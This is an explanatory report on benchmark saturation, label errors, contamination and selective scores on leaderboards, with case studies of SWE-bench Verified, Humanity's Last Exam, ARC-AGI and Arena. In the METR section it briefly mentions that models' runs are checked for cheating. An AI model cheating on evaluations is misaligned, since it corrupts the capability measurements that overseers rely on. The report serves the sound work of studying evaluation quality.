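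The remaining cause is a fault in the benchmark, such as a label error, which is a test item whose official answer is wrong. If 4 per cent of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 96 per cent. METR (2026) gives an example from its own work. If broken tasks capped every score at 98 per cent, METR would have to conclude that no model could do tasks of any length with 99 per cent reliability, however good the models were. Such a ceiling usually shows when strong models from different companies fail the same items and experts who recheck those items find the models' answers correct. A score above the ceiling is suspicious, because a model is most likely to match a wrong answer if it has seen that answer before.

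| Cause | Scores on new questions of the same kind | Scores on a differently built test of the same skill |
|---|---|---|
| Real progress | stay high | stay high |
| Training aimed at the benchmark | stay high | drop |
| Contamination | drop | drop |
| Label errors | stop short of 100% again, if the same process produced the questions | can keep rising |

### How small a gap a benchmark can detect

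Suppose that a model answers a share *s* of *n* questions correctly. The standard error of its score is roughly how much the score would typically vary if the tester had drawn a different set of similar questions. It equals

√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*).

The standard error of the gap between two models is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

On a benchmark of 500 questions, the gap between scores of 97 and 98 per cent has a standard error of 0.99 points, about the same as the gap itself. Two equally good models would score at least that far apart about three times in ten. The gap between scores of 50 and 60 per cent has a standard error of 3.1 points, and chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 700 comparisons. A tester would need about 1,900 questions to separate 97 from 98 per cent at the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors.

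This calculation assumes that the two models answered different questions. They normally answer the same ones, and comparing their answers question by question removes the effect of drawing an easy or a hard set. On a 500-question test, a model that scores 97 per cent gets 15 questions wrong, and one that scores 98 per cent gets ten wrong. In the best case for the tester, all ten are among the other model's 15, so the models differ on only five questions, and the better model gets all five right. The standard error of the gap then falls to 0.45 points. For scores of 50 and 60 per cent, if the better model's errors are again all among the other's, the standard error falls to 1.3 points, and the gap is more than seven standard errors.

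The comparison is more precise in both cases, but near the ceiling it still depends on five questions. If each of the five could have gone either way, one model or the other would win all of them by chance in one of every 16 comparisons. One or two label errors among them could also erase the difference. Readers can make this comparison only if the tester publishes the result for every question. A developer's launch chart that places 98 above 97 doesn't give them enough information to tell whether the ranking is meaningful.

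### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text benchmarks. They started with 61 reports from major developers, published between January 2022 and November 2025, and kept benchmarks that appeared in at least five of them. They then added widely cited benchmarks and some that filled gaps, such as multilingual ones. They call a benchmark saturated if testers can't reliably tell its top models apart and those models' scores are approaching its ceiling.

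To measure saturation, the researchers divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error. If the result is *R*, the saturation index is exp(−*R*²), which is 1 when the top five are tied and approaches 0 as they spread out. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of 0.7 or more, and 14 of those reached at least 0.9.

One choice in the method raises the share of benchmarks that count as saturated. The researchers replaced each benchmark's number of questions with its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results. A benchmark with 500 questions therefore counts as if it had about 22. If its top five models scored between 76.5 and 83.5 per cent, it would have an index of 0.71 and count as highly saturated, although the ordinary formula puts the best model 2.8 standard errors ahead of the fifth. When the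 researchers used the full number of questions instead, only 18 per cent of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, out of five, but their order from most to least saturated hardly changed. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated.

The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark on which every leading model scores 30 per cent can have a high index even though models have plenty of room to improve. The paper calls this stagnation and concedes that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation.

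Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. About 43 per cent of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55 per cent of those over five years old, although this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because having more questions lowers the standard error used to calculate saturation. Expert-written benchmarks seemed to last longer than others of a similar age.

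Akhtar and colleagues found no detectable difference in saturation between public benchmarks and private ones, whose test items developers never see. They conclude that secrecy alone doesn't keep a benchmark useful for longer, although many people expect it to. But their sample contained 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones, so the lack of a difference is weak evidence. Even finding none of the four saturated would have been only weak evidence that secrecy helps, because there would be a 7 per cent chance of that result if private benchmarks saturated as often as the whole sample did. The conclusion is still plausible, since secrecy protects against contamination but not against training on similar questions or real progress.

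### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, which came out in 2023, uses real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a report and the code from before the fix, and must write a change. It passes if its change satisfies automated tests that it can't see. Some tests rejected correct fixes and some reports were too vague, so the benchmark could make models look less capable than they were.

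OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench, in August 2024. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company assessed the risk from its models partly by their ability to do autonomous software engineering, so underestimating this ability could have hidden a danger. Removing impossible problems was also commercially convenient, because it tends to raise scores. The benchmark became a standard part of model launches.

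In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether this was because of the models or the problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems, 27.6 per cent of the set, that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

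The audit found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the problems examined. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required the fix to be written in a particular way. One problem was to add support for Python's type hints, but the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem report. A programmer who solved the problem but gave the function another name would fail. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things that weren't requested in the report. In one case, the report described one bug but the tests covered three. The other 5.1 per cent had various faults.

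The figure of 59.4 per cent applies only to problems that a strong model had trouble with. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4 per cent of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6 per cent, less than three points above the record at the time. That supports OpenAI's view that the benchmark had little room left for higher scores. A model could still score above 83.6 per cent, because some of the 82 problems were extremely difficult rather than impossible.

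OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its staff considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the problem description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included this parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it, information that appears in the project's public release notes. Thirty-one problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the field's gain over the previous six months. The model may have solved some of them by guessing well, so 6.2 points is the most it could have gained from memory on these problems.

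To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models: a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 was given each problem and its original fix, and had up to 15 turns to draw such details out of the other model. All three models reproduced an original fix or exact details of a problem statement for some of the tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the problem's identification number. Because GPT-5 could have given the answer away in its questions, a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks, and staff reviewed the examples that OpenAI published. This is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the problems. OpenAI also concludes that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark, but this is less well supported because it doesn't estimate how many points exposure added to any model's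 score.

OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed, which can reveal tests that are too strict. Tests that are too lenient, and accept broken fixes, would mostly be among the problems that o3 passed, which OpenAI did not check in this audit. This matters for incentives because correcting only the errors that lower models' scores will push scores up. A fairer audit would also include a random sample of the problems that models pass.

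OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and had already begun to use it. OpenAI's contamination check found fewer and milder cases there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. But OpenAI reports results on the public part of SWE-bench Pro, so later models can learn those problems from the web, as earlier models did with SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI says it will also invest in privately written tests.

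### Who gains from a replacement

Researchers who create a successful benchmark gain citations and influence. Dave and colleagues observe that lasting benchmarks, such as the general-knowledge test MMLU, set a direction for later research. An academic probably gets less credit for repairing an old benchmark than for publishing a new one, even when the repair would be more useful.

Developers benefit when a new benchmark replaces a saturated one. If every leading model scores 97 per cent, a company can't use the benchmark to show much improvement at its next launch, whereas a rise from 20 to 40 per cent on a new one looks like a large improvement. Investors may respond to such gains, and Dave and colleagues assume in their simulation that money flows towards high scorers. Developers sometimes pay for the new benchmark themselves, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath.

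A data vendor can gain sales when a benchmark it built becomes standard, because developers then want training tasks that resemble the benchmark and the vendor is well placed to sell them. Scale AI, which built SWE-bench Pro, is one such vendor. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that Scale AI influenced its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

Replacing a benchmark can change the apparent rate of progress even when nobody is trying to flatter a model. METR tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete. When it revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of that length's doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR (2026) attributes the difference to the new tasks, which probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty. It had no rigid rule for selecting them. Testers can detect this effect by running the same models on both versions of a benchmark, as METR did.

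### Who pays for harder tests

Replacing a benchmark gets more expensive as models improve. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) explains this with an economic model in which a question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best models, because every model gets much easier questions right and much harder ones wrong. A question becomes less informative still if models have been exposed to it through contamination or targeted training. Test-makers therefore have to keep writing questions at the limit of what models can do, and fewer and fewer experts are able to write them. An early example in language research was SuperGLUE, the successor to the GLUE benchmark. Models overtook people on SuperGLUE within 18 months.

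Esposito and Zhang also argue that private companies will spend too little on improving benchmarks. A planner who counted the benefit to everyone would keep spending until one more dollar bought only a dollar's worth of benefit. A company that captures a quarter of the benefit stops earlier, when one more dollar would still buy four dollars' worth for society. This could explain why old benchmarks stay in use after they stop being informative.

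The conclusion about cost depends on the assumption that each step up in difficulty costs more than the last. Esposito and Zhang support their case for scarcity with data from micro1, a platform that supplies expert workers and benefits if its clients believe that expert judgement is scarce and undervalued. METR's experience, which doesn't depend on micro1's data, supports the same conclusion.

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. For each model, it fits a curve relating task length to the model's chance of success. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it times are professionals with about five years' experience on average. METR runs each model six times on every task, about 1,000 runs in all, and staff check suspicious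 runs for cheating. An evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks.

Long tasks are the expensive part of replacing a benchmark. METR's January revision increased its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take humans eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. In May 2026 it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR had estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but the confidence interval reached 60 hours because the model could do nearly all of METR's tasks.

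Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours. At an assumed rate of $150 an hour, that would cost METR roughly $480,000, not including the cost of writing the tasks and replacing failed attempts. By the time the tasks are ready, they might also be too easy for the newest models. Tests that don't require timing people are cheaper, but many of their makers screen new questions against current models, which introduces its own bias.

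Sparse human data makes the published figures less certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that no human had completed. Counting the failures raised time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, so the trend is much more certain than the figure for any one model. The reanalysis could not address whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. If METR did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the trend could be wrong too.

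METR's next results came in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added tasks it estimated would take people far longer than its original ones. METR also included open-ended tasks that call for judgement, including one that asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its researchers judged none of the designs useful. They had some reason to be strict, because the models were attempting the researchers' own job. But if they are right, testers can't yet save money by having models write the next round of tests.

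### Necessary and convenient replacements

A test on which every leading model gets the same score has to be replaced if anyone still wants to compare them. Dropping a test that still works is suspicious, particularly when a competitor is ahead on it. OpenAI's decision to drop the benchmark had some features of both cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record, at 80.9 per cent, so OpenAI was dropping a test on which a competitor led. At scores around 80 per cent on 500 problems, the standard error of a gap is about 2.5 points, so the benchmark could still just about separate the best model from the best of six months earlier, but not rivals a point apart.

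The case for retiring SWE-bench Verified doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives. Anyone can read the tests that require a function name the problem description doesn't mention, and OpenAI published evidence of contamination in its own model as well as its competitors'. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also labels the benchmark "Flawed", although Epoch AI still runs 484 of its 500 problems. Epoch AI has worked for OpenAI, but also for Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI's interest may explain when it looked for faults, since it had less reason to look while scores were rising quickly.

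METR's record fits a need for harder tasks better than a desire for attention. In May it warned readers that its existing tasks could no longer measure the best models, and six months later it published results from harder ones. If it had mainly wanted attention, it could have kept announcing record time horizons in the meantime.

The high cost of new tests also creates the opposite risk, that nobody replaces a saturated one. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of Anthropic's automated tests for the ability to do AI research, the company surveyed 16 of its own researchers instead. They said the model could not fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and the company used their answer to justify keeping the model below its next risk level.

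## How choosing questions that models fail distorts a new benchmark

A new benchmark has to be hard for current models, or it will soon need replacing. Its makers also benefit from low scores at launch, which attract attention and suggest that the test measures something models lack. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that now has 2,500 expert-written questions, and cites models' low scores on it, alongside their high scores on older tests, as evidence of its worth. Texas A&M (2026) promoted the exam by quoting Tung Nguyen, one of its contributors, who said that the gap between AI and human intelligence "remains wide". About a thousand specialists contributed to the exam, so the gap it measures is between one model and all of them together, each answering in their own subject.

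Benchmark makers can guarantee low scores by running draft questions on current models and dropping the ones the models answer correctly. The low scores then come partly from the selection, which also raises the share of faulty questions and disadvantages the models used for screening.

### Why screening collects wrong answers

A model can fail a draft question because the question is too hard for it or because the official answer is wrong. Screening keeps the question in both cases.

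Suppose that experts write 1,000 draft questions, of which 5 per cent have a wrong official answer, and that models solve 80 per cent of the sound ones. The models fail 190 of the 950 sound drafts. They are also marked wrong on all 50 faulty drafts, since even a correct response doesn't match the official answer. The makers keep the 240 questions that were marked wrong, and 50 of these, about 21 per cent, have wrong official answers. A model that answered every question correctly would score about 79 per cent.

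This is an application of Bayes' rule. If *e* is the share of drafts with a wrong answer and *p* is the share of sound drafts that models solve, the share of wrong answers among the questions kept is

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *p*)).

The result depends heavily on how good the models are. With *e* fixed at 5 per cent:

| Sound drafts that models solve | Wrong answers among questions kept | Score of a perfect model | Drafts needed for 1,000 questions |
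|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 95% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 10% | 90% | 1,900 |
| 80% | 21% | 79% | 4,200 |
| 90% | 34% | 66% | 6,900 |
| 95% | 51% | 49% | 10,300 |

As models improve, the screen removes more of the sound draft questions but leaves the faulty ones, so equally careful writers would produce a worse benchmark each year. In practice, writers might also make more mistakes, because they have to write harder questions to get past the screen.

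The calculation assumes that models never give the same wrong answer as the question's author. When they do, the screen removes a faulty draft, so the true share of faulty questions is somewhat lower. Expert review can lower it further. If reviewers caught half of the faulty questions and rejected no sound ones, the share in the original example would fall from 21 to 12 per cent, still more than twice the rate among the drafts.

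### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which also sells training data to developers, built Humanity's Last Exam from questions submitted by specialists. Before submitting a question, contributors had to try it on several leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Short-answer questions could be submitted only if every model got them wrong, while multiple-choice questions were allowed one correct model answer, in case it was a lucky guess.

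The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors of accepted questions could also become co-authors of the paper. These rewards attracted experts but also gave contributors a reason to keep trying until the models failed. This would be easy for a contributor whose own answer was wrong, because a model that answered correctly would be marked as failing.

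Phan and colleagues logged about 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. These questions went to human reviewers. The organisers told reviewers that they didn't have to verify a question's full reasoning if this would take more than five minutes, which is a short time for checking a question meant to be at the limit of an expert's knowledge.

Even a few mistakes by contributors could produce a high error rate among the surviving questions. If 18 per cent of the 13,000 survivors had wrong answers, those 2,340 questions would be only 3.3 per cent of the original attempts. This estimate is rough because some attempts were probably revisions of the same question and because reviewers later rejected most of the 13,000.

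### The audit and the makers' reply

The makers expected some errors. Soon after the launch, Scale AI announced a bug bounty for errors that affected a question's validity, and the makers revised the set in spring 2025.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam. It checked the answers using its own literature-searching agent and independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30 per cent of the official answers and supported about 50 per cent, while the other 20 per cent depended on interpretation. Ríos attributes the errors to the rule that leading models had to fail each question. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of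 "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*).

FutureHouse had an interest in the result, because an agent that does badly on a faulty exam looks better once people know about the faults. The exam's makers had the opposite interest. Their own review found that experts disputed 15.4 per cent of the public questions overall, and about 18 per cent in biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rose to 25 per cent, close to FutureHouse's, when they counted every question that even one expert disputed. Much of their disagreement with FutureHouse is therefore about how many experts have to object before a question counts as wrong. Phan and colleagues also announced HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that they would keep updating with corrections and new questions.

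In the largest check, *HLE-Verified*, a third group (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions with outside experts, models and their own reviewers. They accepted 668 as released, revised 1,143 and listed 689 as uncertain. More than 668 had the right answer, because the researchers also revised questions whose only fault was in the explanation, which doesn't affect scores.

One of the wrong answers concerned a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The question asked what share of the pieces the larger model should accept if both are the same model. The correct theoretical answer is exactly 1, but the official answer was less than 1, because different hardware operations can produce tiny numerical differences. A model that understood the method would have been marked wrong, which would have helped the question get into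 the exam.

Zhai and colleagues then compared eight models on the text-only questions before and after their corrections. Their main table of results lists seven, including these four:

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Questions with a revised problem or answer, original | Same questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% |
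| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 36% | 8% | 47% |

After the corrections, GPT-5.2 scored 38 points higher on the revised questions and 10 points higher overall. If scores on the remaining questions stayed the same, the revised questions made up about 26 per cent of the text-only exam. Most of the other models' gains give the same figure.

Models did much worse on the faulty questions until somebody corrected them, as the Bayes calculation predicts. But the researchers used models to help check answers and propose repairs, which could have favoured corrections that models agree with. The researchers also work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested, although Qwen's gain of about 8 points was no larger than most. The corrections raised the scores of all seven listed models but didn't change their order, so the errors distorted the exam's measure of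 how much models know more than its ranking of them.

None of these audits proves how many of the errors came from screening, because question writers are also more likely to make mistakes on hard questions. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to check a random sample of the drafts that models answered correctly and compare its error rate with that of the questions kept.

At launch, GPT-4o scored under 3 per cent and o1 about 8. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* with 55.5 per cent on the text-only questions, without tools. With tools such as web search, Claude Mythos Preview reached 64.7 per cent on the full exam, according to Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*. Zoom warns that search engines have indexed copies of the exam, which may inflate the scores of agents that don't filter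 them out. If between 15 and 26 per cent of the questions are faulty, a perfect model would score roughly 74 to 85 per cent, and the best model would be about 10 to 20 points below that maximum instead of 35 points below 100.

### Unfairness to the models used for screening

Suppose two equally good models, A and B, each solve 600 of 1,000 draft questions, including 480 that both solve. If the benchmark's makers screen the questions with model A alone, they keep the 400 that it failed. Model A scores zero on these, while model B solves 120 of them and scores 30 per cent, so the benchmark shows a large difference between two equally good models.

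On a second run, model A would probably score a little above zero even though it hadn't improved, because a model doesn't always give the same answer. A benchmark maker who screened questions with last year's models and then tested this year's would see a larger jump, partly because the models improved and partly because of the selection.

The effect extends to models related to the one used for filtering. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) compared models' rankings on full and filtered test sets. A model's rank never improved when it came from the same pretrained model as the filtering model. If a company screens questions with a rival's model, the rival could therefore look worse on the resulting benchmark even after releasing a successor.

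The launch scores of Humanity's Last Exam show little sign that the models used to screen questions were at a disadvantage. DeepSeek-R1, which wasn't used for screening, scored 8.5 per cent on the text-only questions, and o1, which was, scored 8.0 per cent on the full exam. xAI's Grok 2 wasn't used for screening either, yet it scored below Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were. Requiring that models from three companies fail each question probably helped, because a question they all fail is likely to be hard for other models of the same period. But a few comparisons between models of different ability can't rule out a disadvantage of a point or two, which was a large part of the score at launch.

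### Checking difficulty against people

Makers can keep a benchmark hard for models with fewer faulty questions if they also require people to solve each one. The ARC-AGI series of abstract puzzles takes this approach, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes its aim as "easy for humans, hard for AI". For the second version, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the makers removed tasks from the evaluation sets if fewer than two people had solved them.

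The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small games on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that ten members of the public attempted each game, and the makers considered it for inclusion only if at least two of them completed every level. The automated difficulty check described in the paper used random play, not the leading models, and a level failed if random moves solved it more than once in 10,000 attempts.

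A game that no one can win will fail the human test. If the makers in the earlier example added such a test, and it let through 1 per cent of the faulty drafts and 90 per cent of the sound ones, the share of faulty questions would fall from 21 per cent to 0.3 per cent. Such a test is affordable for puzzles that need no special knowledge. For a question in an obscure branch of chemistry, makers would have to find and pay a second expert who could solve it without seeing the official answer.

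The human test is weaker evidence that the games are easy. If each person had only a 10 per cent chance of completing a game, at least two out of ten would still complete it about 26 per cent of the time. The paper's statement that humans can solve all the games means that somebody solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all. Six or more people did solve many of the games.

The makers' scoring rule also kept the launch scores low. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. For each level, the makers divide the number of actions a fairly typical successful person needed by the number the model needed, and square the result. A model that completes every level with three times as many actions as the person scores 11 per cent. The makers reasonably wanted to penalise blind trial and error, but a reader who sees 11 per cent could easily conclude that the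 model failed most of the games.

Human testing can't show whether the set-up holds a model back. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* argued that the official set-up did so. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol retain its earlier reasoning and condense long histories, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a large effect in its own tests too. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning between moves. The model used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

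By November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7 per cent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 led on the standard set-up with 81.2 per cent, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent. GPT-6.2 also scored 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, where the best models had scored about 3 per cent in May 2025.

The games in ARC-AGI-3 were checked against people, which made a score of 100 per cent possible, though models still mastered the benchmark within eight months. To get the same score on the original Humanity's Last Exam, a model would have had to reproduce the exam's own wrong answers. The ARC Prize Foundation plans to release a fourth version of its benchmark in early 2027, aimed at tasks that require new ideas. Answers to these tasks may be harder to check than solutions to puzzles, since two people could both succeed with different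 answers.

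## Private testing and selective scores on public leaderboards

A leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes has no answer key that could contain errors, and its questions change every day. The best known is Arena, formerly LMArena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. In April 2025, a group of critics accused it of letting large developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score.

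### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

*Chatbot Arena* (2024), Arena's founding paper, describes anonymous, randomised "battles" in which a visitor types a question, gets answers from two models, and votes before seeing the models' names. Visitors can also compare models whose names they know, but according to Arena's *FAQ* those votes don't affect the ranking.

Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates the strength of every model from all the votes together. If models A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the chance that a visitor prefers A is

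1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)).

If A scores 1,450 and B scores 1,400, the exponent is −0.125. Since 10^−0.125 is 0.75, A should win 1/1.75, or 57 per cent, of their battles. Arena starts from the recorded votes and finds the scores that make them most probable. If A and B had met only each other and A had won 570 of 1,000 votes, Arena would put A 49 points ahead.

The method can also compare two models that visitors have never judged against each other. If A is 100 points ahead of B, and B is 100 points ahead of C, A should beat C 76 per cent of the time. The prediction is reliable only if visitors judged A against B and B against C on similar questions.

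Uneven numbers of votes can also distort rankings. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only when every model had an equal number of comparisons. Otherwise, a new model could look stronger than it was. Arena reweights votes to correct for showing some models more often, but reweighting can't make a score based on few votes more certain. Since November 2025, Arena has therefore published the best and worst rank each model could plausibly hold, next to its actual rank.

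### The findings of "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined records of about two million battles with leaderboard snapshots covering 243 models from 42 developers. Eight of the 13 authors work at Cohere and another works at the Allen Institute for AI, both of which have models on Arena. The authors disclose that they began the study after noticing that Arena was showing one of Cohere's models less often than those of larger companies. Cohere would probably benefit from most of the changes they recommend.

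Arena's public records leave out private tests, so the researchers looked for them by collecting 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asking each anonymous model who had trained it. They identified 27 private variants (versions of a model that differ in training or settings) from Meta before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had ten private variants on the main leaderboard and Amazon had seven, while academic groups had none.

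Asking a model who made it can give the wrong answer. Several of Arena's own experimental systems replied that they were ChatGPT. Some of the variants attributed to Meta identified themselves only once or twice, and some could be other companies' models built on Meta's Llama. A few mistakes wouldn't change the overall finding, though, and Arena did not dispute the count in its reply.

Meta's public entry caused a separate scandal because it was not the model people could download. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports, without naming Meta, that the developer with 27 private variants took second place with its public entry. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the entry to appeal to human voters. Arena then published more than 2,000 of the battles and added the downloadable version to the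 site.

According to Surge AI, a data vendor, the customised model answered a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis instead of a simple answer. Surge AI also reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52 per cent of them. Random votes would produce about the same rate of disagreement if every vote picked a winner, so the finding would seriously undermine Arena's rankings if the 500 votes were typical and Surge AI's judgements were right. But Surge AI has a commercial interest in persuading developers that free votes from the public are a poor substitute for paid experts.

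Singh and colleagues also found that a few developers received most of the data. Whenever a model takes part in a battle, the developer that runs it can collect the visitor's question. By their estimate, OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all the data and Google 19.2 per cent. The 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 per cent, and another 41 fully open-source models received 8.9 per cent.

Developers with more models get more data, but Arena also showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, one Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in 34 per cent of sampled battles. The highest rate for any Allen Institute model was 3.4 per cent. These peaks probably overstate the true rates, because each is the highest of many noisy daily rates and comes from a sample of only 100 to 175 battles, but chance is very unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

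The evidence of bias in how Arena retired models is weaker. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. Counting official retirements, this affected 80 per cent of proprietary models and 87 to 89 per cent of open ones. The figures are stronger evidence of poor disclosure than of favouritism.

Retiring a model can still distort the ranking, because the questions change. The share of questions in languages other than English rose from 24 per cent in April 2023 to 44 per cent in January 2025, so a model retired early keeps a score based on a different mix of languages. In a simulation with four imaginary models, removing one halfway through such a shift changed the ranking. The researchers invented the win rates, so the simulation does not show whether this has happened on Arena.

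### What Arena's data is worth to a developer

To measure the benefit of having Arena's data, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model further, keeping the amount of training constant and varying the share of examples that came from Arena. They then compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's users, with GPT-4o as the judge.

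| Share of Arena data in the training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were specific to Arena, since scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU did not improve. MMLU is a weak control, because its multiple-choice questions don't test whether a model writes appealing answers. Open-ended questions from outside Arena would have shown whether the model had become better at conversation in general.

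Repeated questions are one possible explanation for the gain. Of the questions that Arena sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3 per cent appeared again word for word in January 2025. A developer that collects more questions one month can therefore prepare better for the next. Developers can collect more by testing more private variants. Running three instead of one raised the share of questions that Cohere received from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent.

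### How far the best of many scores overstates a model

Suppose a developer tests *N* equally good variants, and each measured score is the true score plus a random error with standard deviation σ. If the developer publishes only the highest score, that score will usually be higher than the true score.

A single variant has a 93.3 per cent chance of scoring less than 1.5σ above its true score. The chance that ten variants all do so is 0.933^10, or 50 per cent, so half the time the best of ten exceeds the truth by more than 1.5σ. In general, if Φ(*x*) is the chance that one error is below *x*σ, the chance that all *N* are below it is Φ(*x*)^*N*. The average overstatement is the mean of this distribution,

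σ ∫ *x* *N* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(*N*−1) d*x*,

where φ is the bell curve and the integral runs over all values of *x*. It comes to 1.54σ for ten variants and 2.0σ for 27.

Singh and colleagues show that for evenly matched models σ is about 347/√*n* points after *n* votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. This gives the following averages:

| Equally good variants | Overstatement | In points, 3,000 votes each | In points, 1,000 votes each |
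|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 10 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 13 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 14 | 25 |

An advantage of 13 points raises the predicted win rate in any one battle only from 50 to 52 per cent, but it can matter near the top of a crowded leaderboard. Selecting the best score also makes the published margin of error misleading. A 95 per cent margin extends 1.96σ either side of a score, and the highest score among 27 equally good variants will exceed their true score by more than that about half the time.

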